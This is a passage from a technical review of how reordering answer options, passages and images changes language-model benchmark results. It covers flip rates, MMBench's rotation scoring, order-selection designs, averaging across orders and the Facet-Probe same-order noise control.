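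Other irrelevant changes to a prompt have a similar effect. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put long strings of meaningless words in front of questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but its chance of answering a given question correctly rose or fell by 4.3 points on average. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, it fell by 19.7 points. Both figures allow for random variation in the model's sampled answers. The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of zero, so a list of fragile questions for one model would be little use for another.

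### Why timing questions were less stable

All four models changed their choice more often on Alignment questions than on Semantic ones:

| Model | Semantic: accuracy | Semantic: answer flips | Alignment: accuracy | Alignment: answer flips | Progression: accuracy | Progression: answer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | 36.9% | 41.2% | 64.6% | 49.7% | 64.8% |
| Seed1.6 | 76.8% | 22.0% | 33.7% | 48.4% | 81.8% | 26.8% |
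| Qwen3.5-397B | 61.1% | 40.2% | 39.1% | 56.9% | 64.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.4% | 51.2% | 11.7% | 66.1% | 37.4% | 64.8% |

Pei and colleagues attribute this to how alike the clips look. The wrong clips in a Semantic question show a different part of the video, often an obviously different one. In an Alignment question, the wrong clips share footage with the correct one, and the widened clip contains all of the correct clip. When a model can barely tell two clips apart, their positions may affect its choice, much as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspected for text.

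The Progression results favour visual similarity over question difficulty as the explanation for the changed choices. Progression clips consist of the same footage in a different sequence. Seed1.6, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3-VL-8B answered these questions more accurately than the Semantic questions but changed their choices more often, and difficulty alone would predict the reverse. The accuracy figures for three of the models do fit the explanation that Alignment questions are harder. The experiment did not test the effect of similarity directly, which would require varying the similarity of the clips while holding accuracy constant.

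### Five orders for questions about charts

Duan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs See What We See?*, used several orders at temperature zero because their pilot had shown that order had a much larger effect on the average. They wanted to classify the mistakes that vision-language models make with charts. They used reVLAT, a version of a 53-question chart-reading test for people, with new data behind the 12 charts so that models could not rely on remembered answers. The approach comes from Hong, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?*, who had also noticed in a pilot that option order could change a model's answer, so they asked each question 120 times with the orders balanced, for 6,360 trials per model.

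Duan and colleagues ran their pilot with Claude 4 on 20 of the 53 questions. Changing the temperature from 0 to 0.5 or 1.0 did not significantly change its accuracy of about 79%, so they chose zero for reproducibility. Accuracy ranged from 67% to 79% depending on the order of the options, and they decided to use several orders in the full study.

Each question in a 20-question test is worth five percentage points, so the 12-point range amounts to two or three questions. A single run scored on all 20 questions can't produce 67% or 79%, because neither is a multiple of five. The figures must therefore be averages over several runs or leave out some replies.

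A 12-point range in the pilot and a 4-point range in TempCloze could both come from the same instability in individual answers, so the pilot does not show that order matters more for charts than for video. If 40% of questions flipped, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro on TempCloze-Hard, independent flips would give a standard deviation of up to 7 points on 20 questions, compared with 1.5 on 450. The gap between the best and worst of four or five orders is typically about twice the standard deviation.

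For the full study, Duan and colleagues drew five random orders for each question and gave them to four models, for a total of 1,060 trials, or 265 per model. Because they had added an "I'm not sure" option to every question, a true-or-false question has six possible orders, so five covers nearly all of them, while a question with four original options has 120.

They pooled the five orders into one accuracy for each model: 86.4% for Qwen3-VL, 74.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 49.1% for GPT-5. Claude and Gemini differ by four answers out of 265. They gave no confidence intervals, separate scores for each order or flip rates, although they remarked that the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini varied more across orders. They also sorted the 309 wrong answers into categories, including one for order sensitivity, where a model was right under one order and wrong under another. This category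 covers the cases they noticed but doesn't show how common the problem was.

### What a stable average leaves open

If a model's average score barely changes across several orders, the choice among those orders probably matters little to the total score on those questions. On TempCloze-Hard, the scores from the four orders were all within four points of each other. Running just one of them is therefore useful when only the total matters, as in a rough comparison of two models whose scores are far apart.

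The average $\bar{Y}$ does not show how often answers change, and even combined with the correctness flip rate $f$ it leaves a wide range for all-orders accuracy. A question that flips over four orders counts as between a quarter and three-quarters of a correct answer in the average, so all-orders accuracy lies between $\bar{Y} - \tfrac{3}{4}f$ and $\bar{Y} - \tfrac{1}{4}f$. This range is 23% to 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 29% to 46% for Qwen3.5-397B. Because the ranges overlap, determining which model was right in every order more often requires the item-level record of answers to each question in each order.

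Average accuracy can also be stable because a model fails the same questions in every order. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) describes a video test with six options in three random orders. On its deliberately misleading questions, shuffling the options changed accuracy by two points or less for five of the eight open models. The item-level results showed that 75% to 95% of these questions were not answered correctly in any order. Voting over several orders can't correct the answer to a question that a model always gets wrong, but it might help with some questions that the model gets right only in certain orders.

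Balanced gains and losses do not reveal what caused the changes either. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that small models changed 25% to 30% of their answers to law-school admission questions after a shuffle, with roughly equal gains and losses, while leading models changed 0.5% to 6.2%. The paper interprets the balance as a sign that the small models were answering at random rather than reacting to position. But a model could react consistently to position and still show balanced changes if the new order helped on some questions and hurt on about as many others. Distinguishing random answering from a position effect requires the answers to each question under repeated identical prompts as well as under new orders.

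Steady average accuracy also doesn't show whether an attempt to fix the problem has worked. When Hanna and Feng had a GPT model answer MMLU questions in two stages, its flip rate fell substantially, but its accuracy did not clearly change.

The item-level record is easy to keep. The TempCloze order experiment produced 1,800 answers per model, and each fits on one line of a table with the question, the order and the clip chosen. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) notes that every benchmark run already generates such data and that evaluators routinely discard it after computing the total. The paper presents a shared archive with more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models. The archive's format stores the prompt as the model received it separately from the original question, which preserves the order of the options along with the answer.

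## MMBench's rotated questions and other ways to combine orders

After recording a model's answer to every item in every ordering, an evaluator has to combine those answers into a score. MMBench, a 2023 benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images, counts an item as correct only if the model gets it right in every rotation of its options. Other scoring rules give partial credit, count changed answers, or merge the answers into one reply. These rules can produce very different numbers from the same set of answers.

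### Credit only for a full set of rotations

Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *MMBench*, collected about 3,200 questions covering 20 abilities, such as locating objects and comparing colours. Each question has between two and four options. They had two objections to asking each question only once. Guessing alone earns about 25% on four-option questions, which leaves less room to tell models apart, and many models favoured particular letters. Their procedure, CircularEval, has four steps for a question with $m$ options:

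1. Ask the question with the options in their original order.
2. Move every option up one place, with the first going to the end, and ask again.
3. Repeat until the correct option has stood in each of the $m$ positions once.
4. Give credit only if all $m$ answers are correct, and stop at the first wrong one.

In MMBench's worked example, a picture shows four apples and the options are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The model picks "4" when it is labelled A, B or D, but not when it is labelled C. The model gets no credit, although averaging over the rotations would give it three quarters of a mark.

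The strict rule also makes other failures matter more, because one misread reply or one refusal out of four is enough to fail an item. When a reply contained no clear letter, GPT-4 decided which option the reply matched, and it agreed with human readers on 91.5% of such replies. GPT-4v, OpenAI's vision model at the time, declined to answer in 1.8% of passes, often because the question asked it to name a celebrity. Counting every refused pass as correct would have raised its score on the test questions from 74.3% to 76.2%.

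The table compares a single pass with the full rotation rule on the public part of the benchmark.

| Model | One pass | Every rotation | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 83.8% | 79.1% | 4.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 85.1% | 76.4% | 8.7 |
| GPT-4v | 85.1% | 74.3% | 10.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 75.8% | 67.2% | 8.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 73.7% | 62.5% | 11.2 |
| VisualGLM-6B | 63.1% | 36.1% | 27.0 |
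| OpenFlamingo v2 | 36.7% | 2.6% | 34.1 |

Liu, Duan and colleagues point out that the gap between the two LLaVA models grew from 2.1 to 4.7 points, and take this as a sign that the strict rule separates models better. Some of this widening is automatic. If a model had the same chance $p$ of being right in each pass, independently of the others, it would pass all four with probability $p^4$. A small difference in $p$ would then grow by a factor of about $4p^3$, or 1.7 at $p = 0.75$. Differences due to chance grow in the same way as real ones.

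The rule changed the order of the leading models. InternLM-XComposer2 was slightly behind GPT-4v and Qwen-VL-Max on one pass but ahead of both when scored on all rotations. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) later compared the two rules on tests of spatial reasoning, found broadly the same ranking, and concluded that a single order is enough for comparing models. That is reasonable for models whose scores are far apart, but the MMBench results are a reason to check all rotations when the leaders are within a point or two of each other.

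Rotation multiplies the number of model calls. Huang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SciHorizon-Gene*, sampled 2,710 questions about human genes and rotated the options of the multiple-choice ones, which produced 9,010 calls for each of 27 models. MMBench's rule needs fewer calls than full rotation because it stops at the first wrong answer, but the evaluator then doesn't know how the model would have answered in the remaining orders and can't compute an average or a flip rate from the run.

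### Several statistics from the same answers

Suppose a model answers 200 four-option items in four orders each. The following counts are invented:

| Number of orders answered correctly | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 120 | 16 | 14 | 20 | 30 |

*Order-averaged accuracy* gives each item the share of orders in which the model was right:

$$\bar{Y} = \frac{120 \times 4 + 16 \times 3 + 14 \times 2 + 20 \times 1}{200 \times 4} = \frac{576}{800} = 72\%.$$

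*All-orders accuracy* counts only the 120 items that the model always got right, which is 60%. In symbols, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_o Y_{io}.$$

*Worst-order accuracy* is the lowest score from any single ordering:

$$\min_o\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_{io}.$$

The counts above do not determine worst-order accuracy. If the errors on the 50 unstable items were spread evenly, accuracy would be 72% in every ordering, but if the model got all 50 wrong in the fourth ordering, accuracy there would be 60%. Worst-order accuracy is informative only when an ordering means the same thing for every item, such as "reversed" or "correct answer under D". When each item has its own random shuffles, the third shuffle of one item is unrelated to the third shuffle of another.

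*Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (Goliakova, Renard and colleagues, 2025) calls all-orders accuracy "worst accuracy", and *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) calls it "worst-case accuracy". Both papers choose the worst order separately for each item.

The *correctness flip rate* is 25%, because $16 + 14 + 20 = 50$ items are right in some orders and wrong in others. The *answer flip rate* is between 25% and 40%, because the model may have switched between wrong options on up to 30 more items. Calculating the exact rate requires the record of chosen options.

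All-orders accuracy and both flip rates depend on how many orders the evaluator tries. If someone had run a random selection of the four orders in the example, the expected all-orders accuracy would have been 72% with one order, 65% with two, 62% with three and 60% with all four. Liu, Go and colleagues therefore also report a pairwise flip rate, the chance that two different orders of the same item produce different answers. Its expected value does not depend on how many orders the evaluator samples. For correctness alone, an item that is right in $r$ of $K$ orders contributes

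$$\frac{2r(K-r)}{K(K-1)},$$

which adds up to 13.7% in the example, compared with a correctness flip rate of 25%. The difference can be larger in practice. The smaller of Khan and colleagues' two Qwen3 models changed its answer somewhere in eight orders on 77% of items, but two orders taken from the opposite halves of that set disagreed only 42% of the time.

Averaging within each item first matters when items have different numbers of options. Suppose a benchmark has 100 four-option items on which a model averages 80% and 100 two-option items on which it averages 60%. Averaging by item gives 70%. If the evaluator instead pools all rotations as separate questions, the four-option items supply 400 of the 600 answers and the score becomes 73.3%. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* gives this as the reason its pooled scores were sometimes higher than its single-order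 scores.

### How guessing affects each statistic

Consider a model that knows the answer to a share $q$ of four-option items and picks the first option on all the others. It gets the known items right in every rotation. On an item it does not know, the correct option is first in exactly one of the four rotations, so the model is right a quarter of the time. Its order-averaged accuracy is therefore

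$$q + \frac{1-q}{4},$$

and its all-orders accuracy is exactly $q$, because it gets every unknown item wrong in three rotations. This is the case for which MMBench's rule works best. It removes all the credit that the model earned by guessing.

Other ways of guessing give different results. A model might answer unknown items unpredictably, as if it drew an option at random in each order. Or it might settle on one option because of its content, perhaps the longest or the most familiar, and choose it wherever it stands. If that favourite is right a quarter of the time, all three models have the same order-averaged accuracy. With $q = 60\%$ and four rotations, the expected results are:

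| Behaviour on unknown items | Order-averaged | All-orders | Correctness flips | Answer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first position | 70% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Picks at random in each order | 70% | 60.2% | 27.2% | 39.4% |
| Always picks the same option | 70% | 70% | 0% | 0% |

All-orders accuracy gives no protection against the last kind of guess, because a lucky choice based on content is as stable as knowledge. A low flip rate is no proof of knowledge either. The average can be corrected for guessing by solving the formula above for $q$:

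$$q = \frac{\bar{Y} - 1/4}{3/4}.$$

This recovers 60% for all three models. For the 200-item example, it gives 62.7%, close to the all-orders accuracy of 60%. The correction assumes that the model guesses right a quarter of the time. A model that can rule out two of the four options guesses right more often, so the formula's estimate is too high.

A model that guesses at random is also more likely to pass every rotation when an item has fewer options. It passes 1 in 256 four-option items, 1 in 27 three-option items and 1 in 4 two-option items. MMBench includes all three. GPT-4 scored 2.9% under the strict rule when it saw the questions without the images.

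The first row of the table roughly describes a real model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) tested it on every order of the answer options for 191 questions about details in photographs, 107 with four options and 84 with two. When it answered by letter, it averaged 40.3%, and its all-orders accuracy was 7.3%. Chance for this mix of questions is 36%, so a model that knew 7.3% of the answers and otherwise picked a fixed position would average about 40.7%, very close to LLaVA's score. The match is imperfect because LLaVA also gave the same wrong answer in every order on about 10% of the questions, which a model picking a fixed position would never do.

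When Cheng and colleagues removed the letters and scored the text of each option instead, the model's average rose by only six points, to 46.6%, but its all-orders accuracy nearly quadrupled to 28.3% and its answer flip rate fell from 83% to 39%. Most of this change doesn't show up in the average.

### Choosing which orders to run

An evaluator who cannot afford every order has to select some, and the designs differ in what they balance.

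| Design | Example with four options | Orders for 4 / 10 options | What it balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | all 24 | 24 / 3,628,800 | everything |
| Original and reverse | ABCD, DCBA | 2 / 2 | which of any two options comes first |
| Cyclic rotations | ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC | 4 / 10 | the position of each option |
| Latin square with balanced neighbours | ABDC, BCAD, CDBA, DACB | 4 / 10 | positions, and which option directly follows which |
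| Random sample | any $K$ orders | $K$ / $K$ | nothing exactly, everything on average |

A Latin square is a set of $m$ orders in which every option takes every position exactly once. The simplest kind, cyclic rotations, keeps most of the sequence intact. With four options, B comes directly after A in three of the four rotations, and A never comes directly after B. This can matter in a model with a causal mask. In the balanced square in the table, each option directly follows each of the others exactly once. A random Latin square, which Liu, Go and colleagues used, breaks up the sequence but doesn't guarantee that every option follows every other equally often.

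Goliakova and colleagues tested how well a few orders predict the results of all of them. They ran every order for ten models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on 17 tests, most of them MMLU subjects, and compared answer flip rates from small selections of orders with the full rates. The share of the variation in the full rates that a straight-line prediction accounted for ($R^2$) was 0.95 for cyclic rotations, 0.94 for the same number of random orders, 0.83 for the original order and its reverse, and 0.48 for one random pair. A random pair does badly partly because its two orders may differ little. On average, one option keeps its place, whereas reversing four options moves them all.

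A high $R^2$ means that flip rates from rotations rank models and tests almost correctly from stable to unstable. The rates themselves can still differ, and a flip rate from four orders will usually be lower than one from 24. Order-averaged accuracy depended far less on which orders were used. Goliakova and colleagues also found an alternative that takes little compute, for evaluators who can read a model's probabilities. The average probability on the correct answer predicted the full flip rates with an $R^2$ of 0.89, and using extra orders did not improve the prediction.

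Rotations work less well as a substitute for all orders for finding which option a model favours overall. Khan and colleagues averaged the probabilities over the four rotations of each list and, separately, over the four rotations of the reversed list. Every option occupies every position once in both sets, so any difference between the averages must come from the order in which the options follow one another. The top option differed between the two averages on 19% of items for Qwen3-0.6B and 15% for Qwen3-1.7B. It differed between two single orders on 42% and 28%, so averaging over rotations removed about half of the disagreement.

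The best design seems to depend on the number of options. Liu, Go and colleagues studied decision models, which return a probability for each option in one step without generating text. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, averaged its probabilities over several orders, and measured the remaining order sensitivity. The table shows this as the gap, in percentage points, between order-averaged and all-orders accuracy.

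| Test | Options | One order | Four random orders | Eight random orders | All rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| MMLU | 4 | 9.1 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 17.1 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 8.7 |
| Mind2Web | 10 | 12.3 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| MASSIVE | 60 | 11.0 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

With four options, four rotations left clearly less sensitivity to order than four random orders, and about as much as eight. With 60 options, eight random orders left less sensitivity than all 60 rotations. Liu, Go and colleagues suggest that rotations preserve a bias tied to the relative order of the options, which fits the disagreement that Khan and colleagues measured. These results all come from one model design, so random orders may start to do better than rotations at a different number of options in other designs.

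They tried as many orders as there were options, so all-orders accuracy would have fallen on longer lists even if the length caused no additional confusion. OpenAI's Decisions API, a commercial decision model, kept 97.8% of its average accuracy under the all-orders rule when it sorted customer requests into 4 categories and had to be right 4 times. It kept only 44.2% with 151 categories, when it had to be right 151 times. The effect of list length seems much smaller when measured by the pairwise flip rate, which was 10.0% on MMLU, with four options, and 13.5% on the request-sorting test with 151, although these are different tasks.

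### Averaging scores or combining answers

Order-averaged accuracy is the expected score of a single call to the model when the options appear in one of the tested orders, chosen at random. An evaluator can also combine the answers from all $K$ orders before marking them, either by taking the most frequent answer or by averaging each option's probability across orders. The score then measures a system that makes $K$ calls per question, not a single call to the model.

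Majority-vote accuracy can be higher or lower than average accuracy. In the 200-item example, a majority vote would be right on the 136 items the model answered correctly in three or four orders. On the 14 items it answered correctly in two orders, the vote succeeds if the two wrong answers differ and ties if they agree. On the 20 items it answered correctly in one order, the vote fails unless the three wrong answers all differ, which produces a four-way tie. Majority voting would therefore score between 68% and 85%, depending on the wrong answers and the tie-breaks, while the average stays at 72%.

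Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, calculated how the distribution of wrong answers affects the accuracy of a vote. If a model is right in 30% of calls, gives one particular wrong answer in 60%, and gives no answer in the rest, a vote over 16 calls is right only 7.4% of the time. If the same 60% is spread evenly over 32 different wrong answers, the vote is right 88.7% of the time, even though the accuracy of a single call is still 30%.

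Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities can cancel a preference for certain positions altogether, provided that the preference takes a simple form. Averaging the probabilities themselves does not guarantee this. Suppose the score of option $i$ in position $j$ is $c_i + b_j$, where $c_i$ depends on the content and $b_j$ on the position. In rotation $t$, the log-probability of option $i$ is

$$\log p_t(i) = c_i + b_{j(i,t)} - \log Z_t,$$

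where $Z_t$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Over a full set of rotations, option $i$ visits every position once, so the average is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t}\log p_t(i) = c_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}b_j - \frac{1}{m}\sum_t\log Z_t.$$

The last two terms are the same for every option, so the option with the best content score wins. For example, suppose Paris, the correct answer, has a content score of 1, Budapest has 0, and the option listed first gets a bonus of 2. Paris wins 3 to 0 when it is first, and Budapest wins 2 to 1 when it is first. The order-averaged accuracy is 50%, and a vote across the two orders is tied. Averaging the log-probabilities leaves Paris ahead by 1, so the combined system is right. If the effect of a position depends on which options surround it, the terms no longer cancel exactly.

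### What the extra calls gain

*Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (Zhang, 2026) tested this kind of averaging on image questions. Across 28 combinations of a Qwen-family model and a test, averaging log-probabilities over all rotations raised accuracy in 24, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in two. Nine of the gains were statistically significant when tested individually. If averaging had no effect, one or two of the 28 comparisons would be significant by chance, and these would be as likely to be losses as gains. The overall improvement is therefore probably real, even if some of the nine significant gains are not.

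The one significant loss was on EuroSAT, which tests models on sorting satellite images into ten land types. A 4-billion-parameter model fell 2.8 points, from 57.3% to 54.5% (95% interval −4.7 to −1.0), and a 7-billion-parameter model fell 1.3 points (−2.8 to 0.2). EuroSAT lists the same ten options in the same order for every image, so a model that prefers the sixth position also prefers pasture. Cancelling the position preference can therefore remove a preference for a land type that happened to help. When Zhang recomputed the first interval by resampling the ten land types instead of the individual images, it widened to include zero, so the loss may be specific to those ten types.

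Zhang also sorted the options alphabetically before rotating them, so the combined system received the same prompts whatever order the user supplied. Apart from a few exact ties, the answer no longer depended on the user's order. But the model itself was still sensitive to position. On one test, the accuracy of a single call varied between 85.5% and 87.5% as the sorted list was rotated. Sorting the options can therefore reduce a measured flip rate to zero without making the model less sensitive to position.

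The gains are larger for small text models. In Khan and colleagues' tests, averaging over four rotations raised Qwen3-0.6B's score by 5.3 points and Qwen3-1.7B's by 3.8. Adding the second order produced more than half of the gain. Averaging probabilities, averaging log-probabilities and voting gave similar accuracy, but averaging log-probabilities left the fewest flips.

Khan and colleagues asked whether a fixed amount of computing is better used for extra orders or for numerical precision. Each of a model's weights usually takes up 16 bits. Rounding them to fewer bits reduces the data read in each pass but can damage the model. The table compares rounded models that answer in several orders with the 16-bit model answering once. It measures computing by the amount of weight data read, relative to one 16-bit pass, and gives 95% intervals in brackets.

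| Weights and orders | Cost | Qwen3-0.6B, points | Qwen3-1.7B, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, two orders | 1.03 | +3.0 [2.3, 3.8] | +2.8 [2.2, 3.4] |
| 6 bits, two orders | 0.78 | +4.1 [3.2, 5.1] | +3.2 [2.5, 4.0] |
| 4 bits, two orders | 0.53 | −9.0 [−10.6, −7.4] | −2.6 [−4.1, −1.1] |
| 4 bits, four orders | 1.06 | −1.7 [−3.8, 0.5] | −0.7 [−2.3, 1.1] |

Extra orders were a good use of the budget as long as the weights kept at least 6 bits. The saving in the second row is less certain than the gain in accuracy, because one large table of weights stayed at 16 bits. If every pass has to read that table in full, two 6-bit passes read about as much data as one 16-bit pass. The simulation used the simplest available rounding method, and better methods lose less accuracy at 4 bits.

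The 4-bit version of the smaller model chose position A in 78% of its answers and averaged 35.1% in a single order. Combining four rotations raised its score to 47.8%. The higher score is appropriate for a service that asks every question four times, but it is nearly 13 points above what a user would get from one call.

Stronger models have less to gain from combining orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by 0.9 points on MMLU when Hanna and Feng took a vote over four rotations, and the decision model trained by Liu, Go and colleagues improved by at most 1.7 points on any of their tests.

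All of these gains are measured against a single call, so it is unclear whether changing the order helps beyond asking several times. A vote under deterministic decoding needs different orders, but random sampling allows a vote with the order fixed. Li and Li used such a vote as their comparison. They had Qwen3.5-4B answer each MMLU-Pro question 16 times at temperature 0.7, either with the input in a fixed order or with a fresh shuffle for each call, and took the most frequent answer.

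On 768 items set aside in advance, shuffling changed the accuracy of the vote by +0.26 points (95% interval −1.56 to 2.08). On another new set of 384 items, the change was +2.6 points (−0.3 to 5.5). An earlier test on a filtered selection of items had shown a gain of 6.25 points, which did not replicate on either new set. For this model and temperature, the larger test makes a benefit of more than two points unlikely.

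On another task, in which the model had to sort 16 words, shuffling raised the accuracy of the vote from 57.4% to 78.5%, a gain of 21.1 points (interval 14.1 to 28.1), although the accuracy of single calls hardly changed. With a fixed input, the model tended to repeat the same mistake often enough for it to win the vote. Shuffling the words made the mistakes more varied, which split the wrong votes as in Li and Li's calculation. Shuffling also made repeated mistakes less common on MMLU-Pro, but not by enough for either new set to show a clear gain in accuracy.

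## Facet-Probe: separating order effects from repeat-run noise

When an evaluator asks a question in six orders, the answers may differ because the order changed or because a hosted model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The TempCloze experiment doesn't separate these causes, and neither does Song and colleagues' comparison of an order with its reverse. In Facet-Probe, Paruchuri and colleagues separated them with a same-order control, but only for two of their 18 models.

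### Five kinds of reordering

Facet-Probe covers six commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and twelve open-weight models, all run in May 2026. It uses 70 to 200 items from each of 12 tests, and the audit took more than 400,000 model calls. Every model received the same six orders of each item, drawn at random from all possible orders. When an item had fewer than six possible orders, such as one with only two images, Facet-Probe repeated some of them to make six calls.

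The table gives each model's answer flip rate over the six orders.

| Model | Answer options | Evidence passages | Retrieved documents | Image sets | Mixed material | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 11% | 13% | 8% | 10% | 25% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 24% | 11% | 13% | 26% | 17% |
| Gemini-Flash 3 | 17% | 20% | 13% | 14% | 26% | 18% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9% | 23% | 26% | 15% | 24% | 19% |
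| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 28% | 33% | 21% | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 27% | 34% | 29% | 26% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 79% | 72% | 41% | 35% | 84% | 62% |
| All 18 models | 36% | 41% | 26% | 24% | 50% | 35% |

Gemini-Pro had the lowest mean, 13.4%. The measure counts an item if even one of its six answers differs, although the paper's abstract says that the model flips on 13.4% of trials.

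As with TempCloze, trying more orders can only raise such a rate. Paruchuri and colleagues found that testing three orders revealed most, but not all, of the flips that testing six did. ChatGPT 5.5's 9% over six orders is therefore not comparable with the 10% that Song and colleagues found for GPT-6.1-sol over two orders. The two studies also used different questions.

The high rate for mixed material depends partly on how the team scored it. Most of those answers are paragraphs, and their wording changed on 81% to 99% of items, so a Gemini model judged whether the six answers to an item meant the same thing. On 181 items with short factual answers, the judged flip rate was 5 to 11 points higher than the rate at which answers changed between right and wrong. Some of that gap is expected because a model can also switch between two wrong answers.

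More capable models flipped less often, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between capability and mean flip rate. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the capability estimate comes from the same answers as the flip rates and, as Ok and colleagues showed, high accuracy limits the flip rate. Lower numerical precision may also widen the gap between commercial and open models. The team ran all the InternVL models and the largest Qwen and MedGemma models with weights rounded to 4 bits, and Khan and colleagues found that such rounding left a small model with a strong preference for position A.

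Paruchuri and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to find out whether some orders were harder than others for the whole panel:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha_i\,(\theta_m-\beta_i-\delta_o-\gamma_{io}).$$

In the version they used to compare kinds of reordering, $p$ is the chance that model $m$ gives its own most common answer to item $i$ in order $o$. The term $\theta_m$ is the model's general level, $\beta_i$ is the item's difficulty, and $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the item separates models. The term $\delta_o$ is an average shift for each of the six places in the sequence of orders, and $\gamma_{io}$ is the effect of one order on one item, which is the same for all 18 models. When answer options were reordered, the typical size of $\gamma_{io}$ was 0.088, which would move a 50% chance by about two percentage points on an average item. That is tiny compared with a 36% flip rate, so most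 of the flips must be either specific to one model or due to chance. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang similarly found that meaningless text affected different questions in different models.

### The same-order control

The control measures how often answers change when nothing in the prompt does:

1. Send each item six times in its canonical order, with identical prompts.
2. Count the item as flipped if the six answers are not all the same. The share of flipped items is $F_{\text{same}}$.
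3. Send the item in six different orders and count flips in the same way, which gives $F_{\text{reordered}}$.
4. Subtract one rate from the other:

$$\Delta = F_{\text{reordered}} - F_{\text{same}}.$$

Both runs need the same number of calls. Three identical calls would produce fewer chance flips than six, so comparing them with six reordered calls would overstate the effect of order.

Paruchuri and colleagues ran the control at temperature zero on Gemini-Pro 3.1 and Gemini-Flash 3. They planned twelve combinations of model and test and reported eight as verified. They then set aside two of the eight because reordering changed the meaning of most items. Four of the remaining six come from two medical tests: MedFrameQA, where they reordered the images, and MedXpertQA, where they reordered the retrieved passages.

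| Test and model | Six identical calls | Six orders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedFrameQA, Gemini-Pro | 3% | 10% | 7 points |
| MedFrameQA, Gemini-Flash | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| MedXpertQA, Gemini-Pro | 11% | 20% | 9 points |
| MedXpertQA, Gemini-Flash | 15% | 21% | 6 points |

When MMLU-Pro's answer options were reordered, the excess over repeat-run noise made up 51% to 75% of the flip rate. The paper calls this excess substantial, which is fair for MMLU-Pro and for Gemini-Pro on images. But on both medical tests, Gemini-Flash's flip rate across six identical calls was already about 70% of its rate under reordering.

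The differences are also imprecise. MedFrameQA has 195 usable items and MedXpertQA has 150. If the control used all of them and the two rates were independent, the 95% margins of error for Gemini-Pro would be about 5 points on MedFrameQA and 8 on MedXpertQA. For Gemini-Flash they would be about 6 and 9 points, and neither of its differences would be distinguishable from zero on its own. The true margins are probably somewhat smaller because both runs used the same items. All four differences also have the same sign. However, Gemini-Pro's flip rate on MedXpertQA was 20% in this comparison and 30% in the baseline for another of the paper's experiments, a larger gap than the order effect the control is meant to measure.

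### Why the difference is an estimate

Subtracting the two rates cannot show which items changed answers because of the order, since an item that flipped in the reordered run might also have flipped over six identical calls. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore treat $\Delta$ as an estimate of excess instability, and note that it can be negative when noise dominates.

The noise estimate comes only from repeat runs in the canonical order. If a model assigns high probability to one answer in that order but is close to a tie in others, as may happen, the control underestimates the noise in the reordered run. The paper's description of the same-order rate as an upper bound on noise is therefore too strong.

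Noise can also hide an order effect. Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 70% in the canonical order and two others, and 30% in three more, with Budapest taking the rest. Under strict greedy decoding, six identical calls always agree and the six orders always disagree, so $\Delta$ is 100 points. With random sampling at $T=1$, six identical calls in the canonical order disagree with probability

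$$1-0.7^6-0.3^6 = 88\%,$$

and the six orders disagree with probability

$$1-2\times0.7^3\times0.3^3 = 98\%.$$

The difference is now only 10 points, although order shifts the probabilities exactly as much as before. Facet-Probe's results show the same pattern. For answer options, the average difference fell from about 5 points at temperature zero to about 2 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. A measure based on how much accuracy varied between orders, corrected for repeat-run noise, fell proportionally much less (from 13.4 to 10.2 points for Gemini-Pro).

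The other 16 models have no matching control, which the paper lists as a limitation. The nearest substitute covers the six commercial models. The team sent each item three times in each order, took the majority answer, and found flip rates within 4 points of those from single calls. If noise had caused most of the flips, voting should have removed many of them, so this is some evidence of a real order effect in the Claude and ChatGPT models. But the three identical calls disagreed 6% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 19% to 31% of the time for the other five.

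The headline 13.4% for Gemini-Pro also can't be read as the share of items that flip because of order. In the paper's appendix, the same-order flip rates are 12.7% for Gemini-Pro and 18.7% for Gemini-Flash, almost the same as these models' mean flip rates across the five kinds of reordering. The same-order and reordering rates cover different mixes of tests, so subtracting one from the other would be wrong.

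### Why temperature zero is not fully deterministic

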